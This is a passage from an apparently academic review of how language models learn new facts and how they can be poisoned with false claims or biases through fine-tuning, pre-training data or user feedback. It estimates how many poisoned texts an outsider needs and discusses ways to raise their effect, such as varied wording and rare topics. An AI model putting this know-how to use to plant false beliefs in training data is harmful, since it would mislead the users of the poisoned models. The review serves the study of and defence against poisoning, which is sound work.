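In a much smaller model, overconfidence appeared before any fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people. It first learned how common each answer was, such as how many people attended each university, and only later which answer went with which person. Early on, for a person absent from the training data, it gave each university a probability that roughly matched its overall frequency, which is the best prediction possible. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never encountered, though it was less confident about them than about the people in its training data.

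This overconfidence may explain why models learn new facts slowly. A model that already predicts the wrong university for an unfamiliar person has to correct that prediction before it can learn the right one. Zucchet and colleagues found that this correction took many training steps. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the model's performance on the original people collapsed while it learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse.

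In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model forgot old facts as it learned new ones. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them. The difference may be due to the small model's narrow training, though neither group tested this. The small model had learned only biographies, so every new person resembled the people it had already learned about, whereas a Qwen model has learned about many other things.

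The two groups do agree that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and they reproduced their main results in a simple network without attention. They concluded that new facts corrupt the associations stored in the feed-forward layers. This fits the finding that updating those layers alone causes almost all the forgetting in Qwen.

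### Does the model stop attending to the name?

Dang and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, 2026) connect the errors to attention. In a question such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", only the name changes from person to person. The researchers measured how much attention the model gave to the name just before it produced the answer. As the proportion of unknown facts in the training data rose, attention to names fell, and so did accuracy on facts the model had known. Training on known facts increased attention to names.

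Dang and colleagues tested whether the change in attention contributed to the errors by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to what they had been before fine-tuning. The penalty substantially reduced errors on facts of the same type as the unknown ones, and on questions about real people and places. But in a model trained only on known facts, it reduced accuracy by 3.67%, apparently because it prevented a useful increase in attention to names.

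This explanation appears to conflict with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues observed, but weaker attention could be a consequence of damaged storage. Attention in one layer depends on the output of earlier feed-forward layers, so it can change even if training leaves the attention parameters unchanged. For the same reason, a penalty on changes in attention outputs also limits changes in the feed-forward layers before them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether attention or storage fails first.

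Dang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, KnownPatch, which saves a small set of known facts for the end of training. They reserved the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples for known facts and made the rest entirely unknown. With 20%, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts when asked about the invented people, and slightly more accurate when asked about real people and places. Even 5% at the end gave much better results than the same examples shuffled into the rest of the data.

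The test questions were not in the training data, and KnownPatch helped even with types of fact that the added examples did not cover, so the model can't have relearned those answers from the examples. At least some of the answers must still have been stored in the model but hard to retrieve. Kaplan and colleagues likewise suggest that some of the forgetting they measured may be a failure of recall. This is a further problem for the capacity explanation, in which new facts displace old ones from storage.

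### Similar words or similar meanings

Both groups found that damage spreads between similar inputs, but Kaplan and colleagues varied the name of the subject, while Dang and colleagues varied the wording around it. Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning questions about unknown facts, then tested it on questions about known facts. Performance dropped by about 26% when the test questions kept the original form. When they were rewritten with similar wording, it dropped by 19% if the meaning was the same and 17% if the meaning was different. When they were rewritten with different wording, it dropped by only 6 to 7%, and meaning again had little effect.

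Kaplan and colleagues attribute their result to semantic overlap, but Bergadena resembles Bergamo only in spelling. Both sets of results are consistent with damage that spreads through shared fragments of text. Shared wording alone does not seem to be enough, because questions about the random identifiers had the same wording as questions about real cities and caused little forgetting. The invented people in the other study all had realistic names, so similar wording may do serious damage only when the names are also similar.

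### What a single claim might damage

In the experiments with invented places, Kaplan and colleagues always added at least a thousand facts, and even at that scale realistic names caused losses of several points. A poisoner may want to add only one fact. If the associative-memory account is right, the typical disturbance to old facts grows with the square root of the number of new ones, so a single new fact would cause about one ninetieth as much disturbance as 8,000 with the same average overlap. This is only a rough guide, since the account leaves out much of how a real model works.

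An average also hides which old facts are most at risk. The false claim that cakes bake at 450°F probably overlaps heavily with what the model knows about bread, ovens and other temperatures, and very little with what it knows about capital cities. Any damage should therefore be concentrated in what the model knows about baking, and a broad test of general knowledge might miss it.

By the same reasoning, planting a false claim may make a model forget more than planting a behaviour does. A false claim about cakes has to mention cakes, so it may overlap with facts the model already stores about them. Someone who plants a behaviour can choose a nonsense phrase as the trigger, which may overlap with stored facts as little as a random identifier does. None of these studies compared the side effects of planting claims and behaviours.

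Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement of what a single text does to a model, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords. They then taught each text to a model in a separate experiment. During ordinary fine-tuning or continued pre-training, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model was also more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

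The researchers call this spillover "priming." They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging over a set of related prompts. Priming was strong when the model, before training, gave the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in the text it was to learn, and weak when the probability was higher. This relationship was visible after only three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, facts that conflicted with common knowledge likewise caused more priming than mundane or scrambled versions. A contested claim is almost by definition one to which the model gives a low probability, so it may cause more priming than a plausible new fact.

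The spillover from a text about colours was much weaker on prompts about countries or jobs. Sun and colleagues also reduced priming by half or more without preventing the model from learning the text. The priming score measures how far a new word spreads, not how many old facts the model forgets, so a high score need not mean a wrong answer. If a word's probability rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still almost never use it.

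Earlier studies of single false claims mostly changed the model's parameters directly. In *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) wrote false biomedical statements into GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and repeated the test for 1,038 facts. The model came to prefer the false statement to the true one in 99.7% of cases. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 7.82 before and after the edits. But perplexity is averaged over a lot of text, so a few new errors about related drugs would barely affect it. The editing method also makes a narrow change to one layer, whereas ordinary training can alter the whole model.

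In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted false or biased statements in models using several methods, including fine-tuning a single layer. They report that planting one such statement had little effect on general knowledge and reasoning. But a single sentence linking women with poor performance in mathematics could make models give more biased answers to other questions, including some about race. A model can therefore keep its scores on general tests and still change in ways those tests do not measure.

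No published experiment seems to have taught a model one false claim through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and then counted the known facts it got wrong. Such an experiment would need to test facts closely related to the claim and unrelated facts, and to vary the number of known facts of the same type in the training data, which made a large difference in the experiments by Dang and colleagues.

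## What makes a new fact stick?

A model can memorize a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. In the 2024 experiments on slow learning, Gekhman and colleagues trained their model on only one wording of each question, so their results don't show how quickly it would have learned the same facts from varied text. A poisoner can produce varied text almost as easily as repeated text. If the single wording caused much of the slowness, then slow learning protects a model against false claims less than these experiments suggest.

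### Biographies a model could recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half, who had appeared in training only through their biographies.

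With one biography per person, a model of 124 million parameters learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, still could not answer the questions reliably. Changing the text made far more difference:

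| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When the model had learned only one version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer just after the person's name in about 2% of cases, hardly better than guessing, but almost every time just before the employer's name appeared. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date, university and subject, which a question giving only the person's name does not supply. When the sentences came in varying orders and wordings,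 the name was the only reliable clue to the employer, and the classifier could identify the employer from the name alone.

A large pre-trained model may do better than a small one when a fact appears in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people also improved its answers about people who had only one. A commercial model has already trained on varied text about many people, so it may store a new fact in a usable form more readily than a small model trained only on fixed biographies.

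### Gains that fade between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed ordinary pre-training of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages of invented facts, including one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, 100 training steps apart, while others appeared in ten paraphrases. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to key phrases from the passages.

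The probability the model gave the new fact rose after each exposure, then declined until the next one. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the exposure, so each doubling of the wait reduced that share by about the same amount. Repeating the exact text produced larger gains than paraphrasing, even on reworded test sentences, but the model lost them faster. A thousand steps after the last exposure, the two methods had reached a similar level.

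Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn a fact only if the gap between exposures stays below some limit. Beyond that limit, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. They estimated the limit by extrapolating their forgetting curves, so its exact value is uncertain. If they are right, an outsider who plants a claim in pre-training data has to consider what share of the data is poisoned as well as how many documents are, because the same number of documents will be further apart in a larger collection.

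### Facts that work in only one direction

Paraphrases do not help with every kind of question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a work called "A Journey Through Time". The name came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

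When the training text and the question both gave the description first, the largest model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time. When both gave the name first, it supplied the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order used in training, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. For facts learned with the name first, a question that gave the description did not make the right name more probable than a random one. Other model sizes, another model family, more data and extra facts stated in both orders did not help.

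The model can reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so it can handle the logic. The problem comes from next-token prediction. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington trains the model to predict the title from her name, but never her name from the title. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. It found that a model could answer the reversed question only if its training had required it to predict the entity that came first in the original statement. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

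Training on more text does not remove the reversal curse, because most facts are rare. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. The paper proposes training on each text backwards as well as forwards, while keeping the words within each name in their original order.

A poisoner's documents might all state that a company owns a brand, always naming the company first. A model trained on them might then mention the brand when asked about the company, but fail to name the company when asked who owns the brand. This matters less for claims that have no valid reverse, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every statement has one. For example, even if cakes bake at 450°F, something baking at 450°F need not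 be a cake, and most users will ask how to bake a cake rather than what bakes at that temperature.

Changing the language of a question can hinder recall as much as changing its direction. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training data. In a model with 360 million parameters, seeing a fact once in Arabic or English counted on average only 0.9% as much toward answering questions in the other language as seeing it once in that language. The figure was 5.9% for a model with seven billion parameters. A false claim planted in English may therefore have little effect on answers in Arabic, although these models had far less training than a commercial one.

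### When repetition starts to hurt

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, studied when repetition stops helping. They inserted new documents during the continued pre-training of OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To study paraphrasing, they used six documents and varied the batch size.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained on repeated copies of the original text, with a batch size of 64, improved on questions that required inference for about 20 exposures. Its performance then levelled off and fell sharply as it overfitted to the exact wording. When the training text alternated between the original and nine paraphrases, performance kept improving for about 40 exposures. This benefit appeared only in models with at least seven billion parameters, and paraphrases slightly hurt the performance of the one-billion-parameter model.

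Large batches gave much the same protection. The new documents took up a fixed amount of each batch and general text filled the rest, so a larger batch diluted them. At a batch size of 256, repetition worked nearly as well as paraphrasing on the inference questions. On facts stated outright in the documents, paraphrasing helped the larger models when batches were small, but at 256 it worked less well than repetition for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

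Lee and colleagues use this pattern to explain an apparent conflict in earlier work. Chang and colleagues, who found no lasting advantage in paraphrasing, used batches of 2,048, while Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that it helped, used batches of 96. Batch size is probably not the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li's main model was far smaller than any that benefited from paraphrases in the newer study. They also trained it from scratch and got their best results by shuffling sentences as well as rewording them.

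If batch size matters this much, varied wording should help a poisoner more in fine-tuning, where batches are often small, than in pre-training. But developers tend to remove duplicate text from pre-training data, which would leave few word-for-word copies of a claim.

Lee and colleagues had more success when they rewrote the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers, which they call auxiliary views. In one experiment, they resumed the original pre-training of the seven-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 1,024, and inserted text about the documents at each of 100 steps. They compared four mixtures, all with the same number of tokens about the documents. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

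| Text inserted | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The auxiliary views contained the exact answers to the factual questions less than a third as often as the originals, yet the trained model learned those facts better from the views. The choice of model to write the views made little difference. The best factual accuracy was between 38.5% and 40.5% for all eleven generator settings, and larger generators were no better. But even with the best mixture, the trained model got more than half of the questions about stated facts wrong. The documents were long, technical and full of facts, so the model could see one a hundred times without learning a particular fact.

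### Variety without new sentences

Paraphrases might help because they express a fact in more ways, or just because they keep the model from training on the same input repeatedly. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, tested a method that varies the input without paraphrasing the facts. They replaced randomly selected input tokens with other tokens, but still trained the model to predict the original text. One corrupted input reads "Michael ensures continues to lead product development like the irrigation Scientific Officer". The selection changed every epoch, so the model almost never trained on the same input twice.

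The researchers used low-rank adapters to train Mistral-7B on four sets of documents. The model answered 13.8% of the test questions correctly before training, 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training on text corrupted with random replacements. On one of the sets, descriptions of 24 fictitious companies, the model began to overfit after about seven epochs of ordinary training, whereas training on the corrupted text remained stable.

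In a further test on the companies, the researchers replaced tokens with a special mask token instead of random ones. Training on the corrupted originals gave an accuracy of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text. Repeating identical inputs therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, but not all of it, since adding paraphrases to corruption improved accuracy further. An outsider could not use this method directly, because only the person who runs the training can corrupt the inputs afresh in each epoch. But the model might learn an outsider's claim more easily if the developer trained this way.

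### How much variety does a model need?

With enough varied text, a model can learn nearly everything in a short passage. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewritten versions of 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They used seven standard prompts to turn each passage into texts such as case studies, dialogues and teachers' explanations. They then tested the model on 974 questions without showing it the passages.

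Before training, the model answered 31.3% of the questions correctly. With the passages in its prompt, it answered 91.4% correctly, a reasonable upper limit for what training on them could achieve. The last column of the table shows how much of this gap the training closed.

| Synthetic samples per passage | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.2% | 45% |
| 27 | 70.7% | 66% |
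| Up to 3,200 | 91.3% | Nearly all |

Five samples closed almost half of the gap and 27 closed two thirds, but closing the last third took more than a hundred times as many samples as those 27. Gaber and colleagues found a similar pattern with invented facts that appeared in up to 1,000 varied documents. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each additional exposure helped less even though the documents varied.

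The amount of training text did not by itself determine how well a model learned new facts. Tang and colleagues compared several ways of generating training text, using 120 million tokens from each. Simple rephrasing led to an accuracy of 86.9%, while SEAL, an older method that uses reinforcement learning to train the generator, reached only 74.2%. SEAL's texts were far more repetitive than the others, which probably explains much of the difference, though they differed in other ways too.

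### How much of the slowness belongs to the model?

When researchers say that models "struggle" to learn new facts in fine-tuning, they may mean that a model is slow to fit the training examples, or that it cannot use what it has fitted. Training on a single wording of each fact does not explain the slow fitting. Gekhman and colleagues measured it with the same questions they had used for training, and repeating one wording should be ideal for that test. Chang and colleagues found that exact repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing. The need for several exposures, and perhaps several dozen, therefore seems to come from the model and the training settings, such as the learning rate.

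When a model has fitted a fact but cannot use it, the cause is much more the wording of the training text than the number of repetitions. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not use facts after more than a thousand passes over one version of a biography, but could when the same facts appeared in five differently worded versions. The later experiments show smaller effects in the same direction, in models much closer to those people use.

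A pre-trained model can still learn something from a single wording of a fact. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) collected 126 facts about events in 2024 and wrote one training question for each. After fine-tuning, five models correctly answered 45% to 61% of reworded questions that shared only essential names with the originals, whereas most had scored 5% to 10% before training. On questions that required applying the facts more broadly, they scored only 21% to 30%.

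The same researchers also presented the facts as exercises in translating French sentences into English. This time the models answered only 12% to 22% of the direct questions. Jan and colleagues suggest that translation requires less understanding than answering questions does. A simpler explanation is that the French sentence already contains the fact, so the model can translate it correctly without storing it. If so, a model would be less likely to learn a false claim from fine-tuning data when it has to translate or summarise a text containing the claim than when it has to supply the claim from memory.

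The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that a model needs repeated exposure to a new fact, but little evidence of how many varied texts it needs before it can use the fact. Varied wording does not solve every problem either, since training GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of a fact in one direction taught it nothing about the reverse direction.

### Counting exposures for one fact

How many times a model is exposed to a fact depends on the form of the training data. The table compares a question from Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, a passage from Tang and colleagues' experiments, and a hypothetical set of 300 short documents that each state one claim.

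| Training data | Different texts | Exposures to one fact | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, 50 epochs | 1 | 50 | The same question |
| 27 samples of a passage | 27 | At most 27 per epoch | New questions about the passage |
| 300 short documents | 300 | 300 per epoch | Depends on the poisoner's aim |

An exposure means something different in each row, so these figures are not on one scale. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model only on the answer, so a five-token answer provides 250 tokens of training over 50 epochs. The samples in Tang and colleagues' largest dataset averaged about 190 tokens. At that length, 27 samples would provide about 5,000 tokens per epoch and 300 documents about 57,000, but much of this text would not be about the fact being tested. The researchers had about five test questions for each passage, and a sample might omit the fact needed to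 answer one of them. A short document might also state its claim several times, which could count as one exposure or several.

The spacing between repetitions also differs. Gekhman and colleagues' model was trained on each question about once every 48 updates. Three hundred documents could appear several to a batch in a small fine-tuning dataset, or thousands of updates apart in pre-training. Chang and colleagues' forgetting curves suggest that the model would retain much less with the wider spacing.

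The results also measure different things, as the last column shows. The 70.7% in Tang and colleagues' experiment is an average over new questions, many of which the model could answer before training, so it is not the probability that 27 samples will teach a given fact. Both groups used true information, so neither result accounts for the extra exposures that a contested claim might need.

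## How much poisoned text does a false claim need?

An outsider supplies only part of the training data, so how much poisoned text they need to plant a false claim depends on whether success is determined by the number of poisoned texts or by their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters for the behaviours they planted. For false claims, the share seems to matter in one set of experiments and the number in another.

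### True and false versions of the same facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, chose 52 well-known facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck and that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and paired each with a plausible falsehood (a ball, the tiger). They wrote both versions in five styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, and in ten prompt formats. Then they continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone.

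Each run lasted 12,000 steps with four texts per step, which makes 48,000 texts, or about 920 for each fact. The counts in the table are estimates based on that figure.

| False share of the texts | False texts per fact | True texts per fact | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 830 | 5–9% |
| 50% | 460 | 460 | 27–33% |
| 90% | 830 | 90 | Over 55% |
| 100% | 920 | 0 | Over 55% |

An answer counted as false if it matched the planted alternative. The highest rate of false answers was about 64%, in the largest model. For most shares of false text, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, so the false texts mostly replaced true answers with false ones and did not make the models more uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, a false share of 50% to 100% flips more than 55% of responses, but the detailed results support this only for shares of 90% and above. With equal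 numbers of true and false texts, between a third and a half of the answers were still correct.

Churina and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for the true and false answers at intervals during training and recorded which was higher. The preference often stayed the same for a long stretch and then flipped within a few checkpoints. The researchers suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches some threshold, and then quickly takes over. The scoring may explain part of the abruptness, because even if the probability of the false answer rises steadily, the recorded preference changes only once, when the false answer overtakes the true one. Either way, an outsider who supplies slightly too little text may see no change in the model's answers.

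Models' answers moved further towards the false claim on common, concrete facts than on specialised or time-specific ones. This is surprising, since a model should have seen common facts more often in training. The same few questions, including the one about the hockey puck, were the most vulnerable at nearly every model size and share of false texts. Several of the false texts on that question describe street hockey, which people often play with a ball, so they contradict less of what the model has learned than they seem to. With only 52 facts, it is hard to separate the effect of a fact's familiarity from the effect of how plausible its replacement is.

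These runs damaged the models in other ways. Scores on a test of everyday reasoning fell sharply, and late in training, models asked to justify a false answer produced repetitive text and fragments. Training on unpoisoned texts did much less harm. No developer would train a model on a few dozen facts repeated hundreds of times, so the percentages are a poor guide to real training runs.

### What one user's feedback can do

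Many developers also train models on users' ratings of their responses, a method known as preference tuning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can prompt a model and rate its responses but cannot write them. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false statement, then rates that statement positively when it appears. The researchers simulated such ratings, mixed them with ordinary feedback, and trained Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the combined data.

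One set of claims was false financial news, such as a 9% drop in the S&P 500 share index. The attack succeeded when the model chose the false statement over a true one in a two-option question. With no poisoned data, the model chose the false statement 34% of the time. The increase over that rate became statistically significant at 100 poisoned samples. The rate was 73% with 100 poisoned samples among 10,000 ordinary ones, and 80.7% with 200 in a dataset of 2,000. The poison share was about ten times as high in the smaller dataset, but the success rate was less than eight points higher. Hillel and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

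The 73% is less impressive given that random guessing would pick the false statement half the time, and the unpoisoned model already picked it a third of the time. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the attack failed for both false news and invented facts about a non-existent animal called a wag. This was true in datasets of up to 5,000 samples, even when 2,000 of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned samples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

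The restriction on the attacker seems to account for much of this weakness. When the researchers put the false answers about invented subjects directly into the training data, using 200 samples out of 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in answer to 93% of open ones. So a couple of hundred examples can teach a model a fixed answer about something it has never encountered, if the attacker controls both the question and the answer. A user who can only rate responses needs the model to apply what it learned from a contrived prompt to an ordinary question.

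The training method also mattered. When the researchers repeated the attack on invented facts with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, they reported an effect of about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Their main method had raised the two-option rate from 5% to as much as 65%.

### What the false statements compete with

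The two sets of results may be compatible, because the share of false text was measured against different kinds of data. The rest of the data included true statements of the same facts in the experiments on well-known facts, but was ordinary conversation with little bearing on the false news in the feedback experiments. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the planted claim because it is largely unrelated to it. What follows is an inference from their results and those of Churina and colleagues, and neither group tested it directly.

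Suppose the training data contains *f* false statements of a fact, *t* true statements of the same fact, and *u* texts about other things. The poison share is

*f* / (*f* + *t* + *u*)

but a model that learns how often each answer follows the question will give the false answer a probability closer to

*f* / (*f* + *t*)

Adding unrelated text lowers the poisoned share of the whole dataset, but not the share of statements on the subject that are false. With 100 false news items among 10,000 unrelated samples, about 1% of the dataset is poisoned, but nearly all the statements on the subject are false. If the dataset contains only texts about hockey, and half say "puck" and half say "ball", both shares are 50%.

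The results of Churina and colleagues roughly fit the second fraction. If 30% of the answers matched neither version, the middle of the reported range, then about 10% of the remaining answers were false when 10% of the texts were false, and about 43% when half were. When 90% of the texts were false, at least 79% of the remaining answers were false. Even when all the texts were false, the models gave some true answers, presumably because they had learned them in the original pre-training.

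In these experiments, the number of false texts rose with their share, so the low rate of false answers at 10% could be due to too few false texts. The timing of the flips makes this less likely. When all the texts were false, a shift in preference was visible after about 1,000 steps, when the model had trained on roughly 77 false texts per fact. At a 10% share, the model trained on about 90 false texts per fact over the whole run and still gave few false answers. The comparison is imperfect because a model's preference can shift visibly without producing many false answers.

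Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran a better test in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In one series, they kept 465 true statements about each target capital in the data and varied the number of false ones. They measured the model's preference for the false capital on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the true and false capitals score equally well.

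| Model | False statements added | *f* / (*f* + *t*) | Average preference for the false capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 500 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The agreement is close, but partly by luck, because the preference score is an average over tokens and does not measure how often the model gives each answer. With 500 false statements against 465 true ones, both models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000 false statements, they preferred it in every case. A moderate change in the average preference can therefore move a model from preferring the false capital about half the time to preferring it every time.

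In a separate run with 999 false statements spread over all the target capitals, the models gave the first token of the false answer a probability of about 13%, compared with less than 1% after truthful training. But neither model produced a false capital in any of its 55 prompts. This supports the idea that a steady rise in probability can look like a sudden change in the models' answers.

Without true statements in the data, far fewer false ones were enough. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B preferred all twelve false capitals after 128 presentations of each. But the training settings also differed, including a learning rate several times as high, and the researchers ran each model only once. The number of true statements is one of the things they want to vary separately. A clean test would hold the number of false statements constant, vary the true statements in one set of runs, and vary the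 unrelated text in another.

Fact-checking systems that retrieve documents before answering are also easier to mislead when there is less to contradict the false claim. *ADMIT* (2025) added one to five misleading passages per claim to the collection that such a system searches. It reports success rates of 98% for claims on which the available evidence was inconclusive, 75% when the model and the retrieved evidence disagreed, and 52% when both agreed with the recorded verdict. The models were not trained on these passages, so this is only a parallel to fine-tuning.

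#### Does truth have an advantage of its own?

One might hope that true statements win when the numbers are equal, because they fit better with everything else the model learns. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the share of probability that went to the correct solution:

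*P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + total *P*(false)]

The total covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%. When they all followed one consistent false rule, the four model sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Truth had no advantage over this false rule, but it had a small advantage over a different one, for which the largest model scored 55.6%.

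A poisoner's documents normally all make the same claim, so they resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors. A commercial model has already learned far more than these small ones, but it may favour true claims mostly because they appeared more often in its earlier training.

#### Count or share?

If this account is right, the claim determines whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset matters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one document in a million gives the usual temperature for baking a cake. A dataset of a billion documents then contains 1,000 true statements, and an outsider needs about 1,000 false ones to match them. A dataset of ten billion contains 10,000, so the outsider needs ten times as many. For a well-documented fact, the number of poisoned documents needed would therefore grow with the dataset, and their share would be what matters.

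Even a very large dataset might contain no true statements that contradict a false claim about an obscure company. A fixed number of poisoned documents could then be enough, as it was for the behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted. A larger dataset could still require more of them if the model forgets the claim between exposures, an effect that Chang and colleagues measured. A true fact that the model learned at an earlier stage could also raise the number, even if the current data never mentions it.

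An outsider could also choose which stage of training to poison. A fine-tuning dataset may contain few recipes, so a false baking temperature there would compete mainly with what the model has already learned. In pre-training data, it would compete with every page that gives the correct temperature.

### Biased comparisons in pre-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a bias planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, up to seven billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data. In one of the four attacks, these documents were conversations in which an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison.

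Half of the 100 comparisons were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half were factual, and the target was the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the poisoned data and kept 10 for testing. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe responses and then applied direct preference optimization.

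The poisoned models still favoured the target more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. In one example, the largest model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up figures for their areas. But a result counted as a success if the model gave a higher probability to a response that favoured the target than to its opposite, which could happen without the model ever producing the false response.

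The amount of poisoned text was also very large. One tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. The poisoned conversations were short, often a question and a sentence or two in reply, so a million tokens would hold many thousands of them. The model would have trained on the same 40 questions repeatedly. Ordinary web text gives the height of Everest many times, but probably compares it directly with Mont Blanc far less often.

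Zhang and colleagues also report that poisoning can persist at 0.001% of the data, a hundredth of the 0.1% dose. They tested the lower dose only for the attack that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, so the result does not establish a minimum for false claims. They consider 0.1% feasible for an outsider because an attacker who edits Wikipedia at the right moments could control an estimated 0.27% of the data used for OLMo, the open model whose training they copied. That estimate covers tokens of any content, however, and an outsider inserting a million tokens about one pair of printers would have to hide an unusual amount of repetition.

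The bias survived later training, which fits the idea that false statements compete with true statements of the same fact. Conversations chosen to make a model helpful and harmless would seldom cover which printer is better or which mountain is taller, so they would do little to correct the bias.

### Medical misinformation

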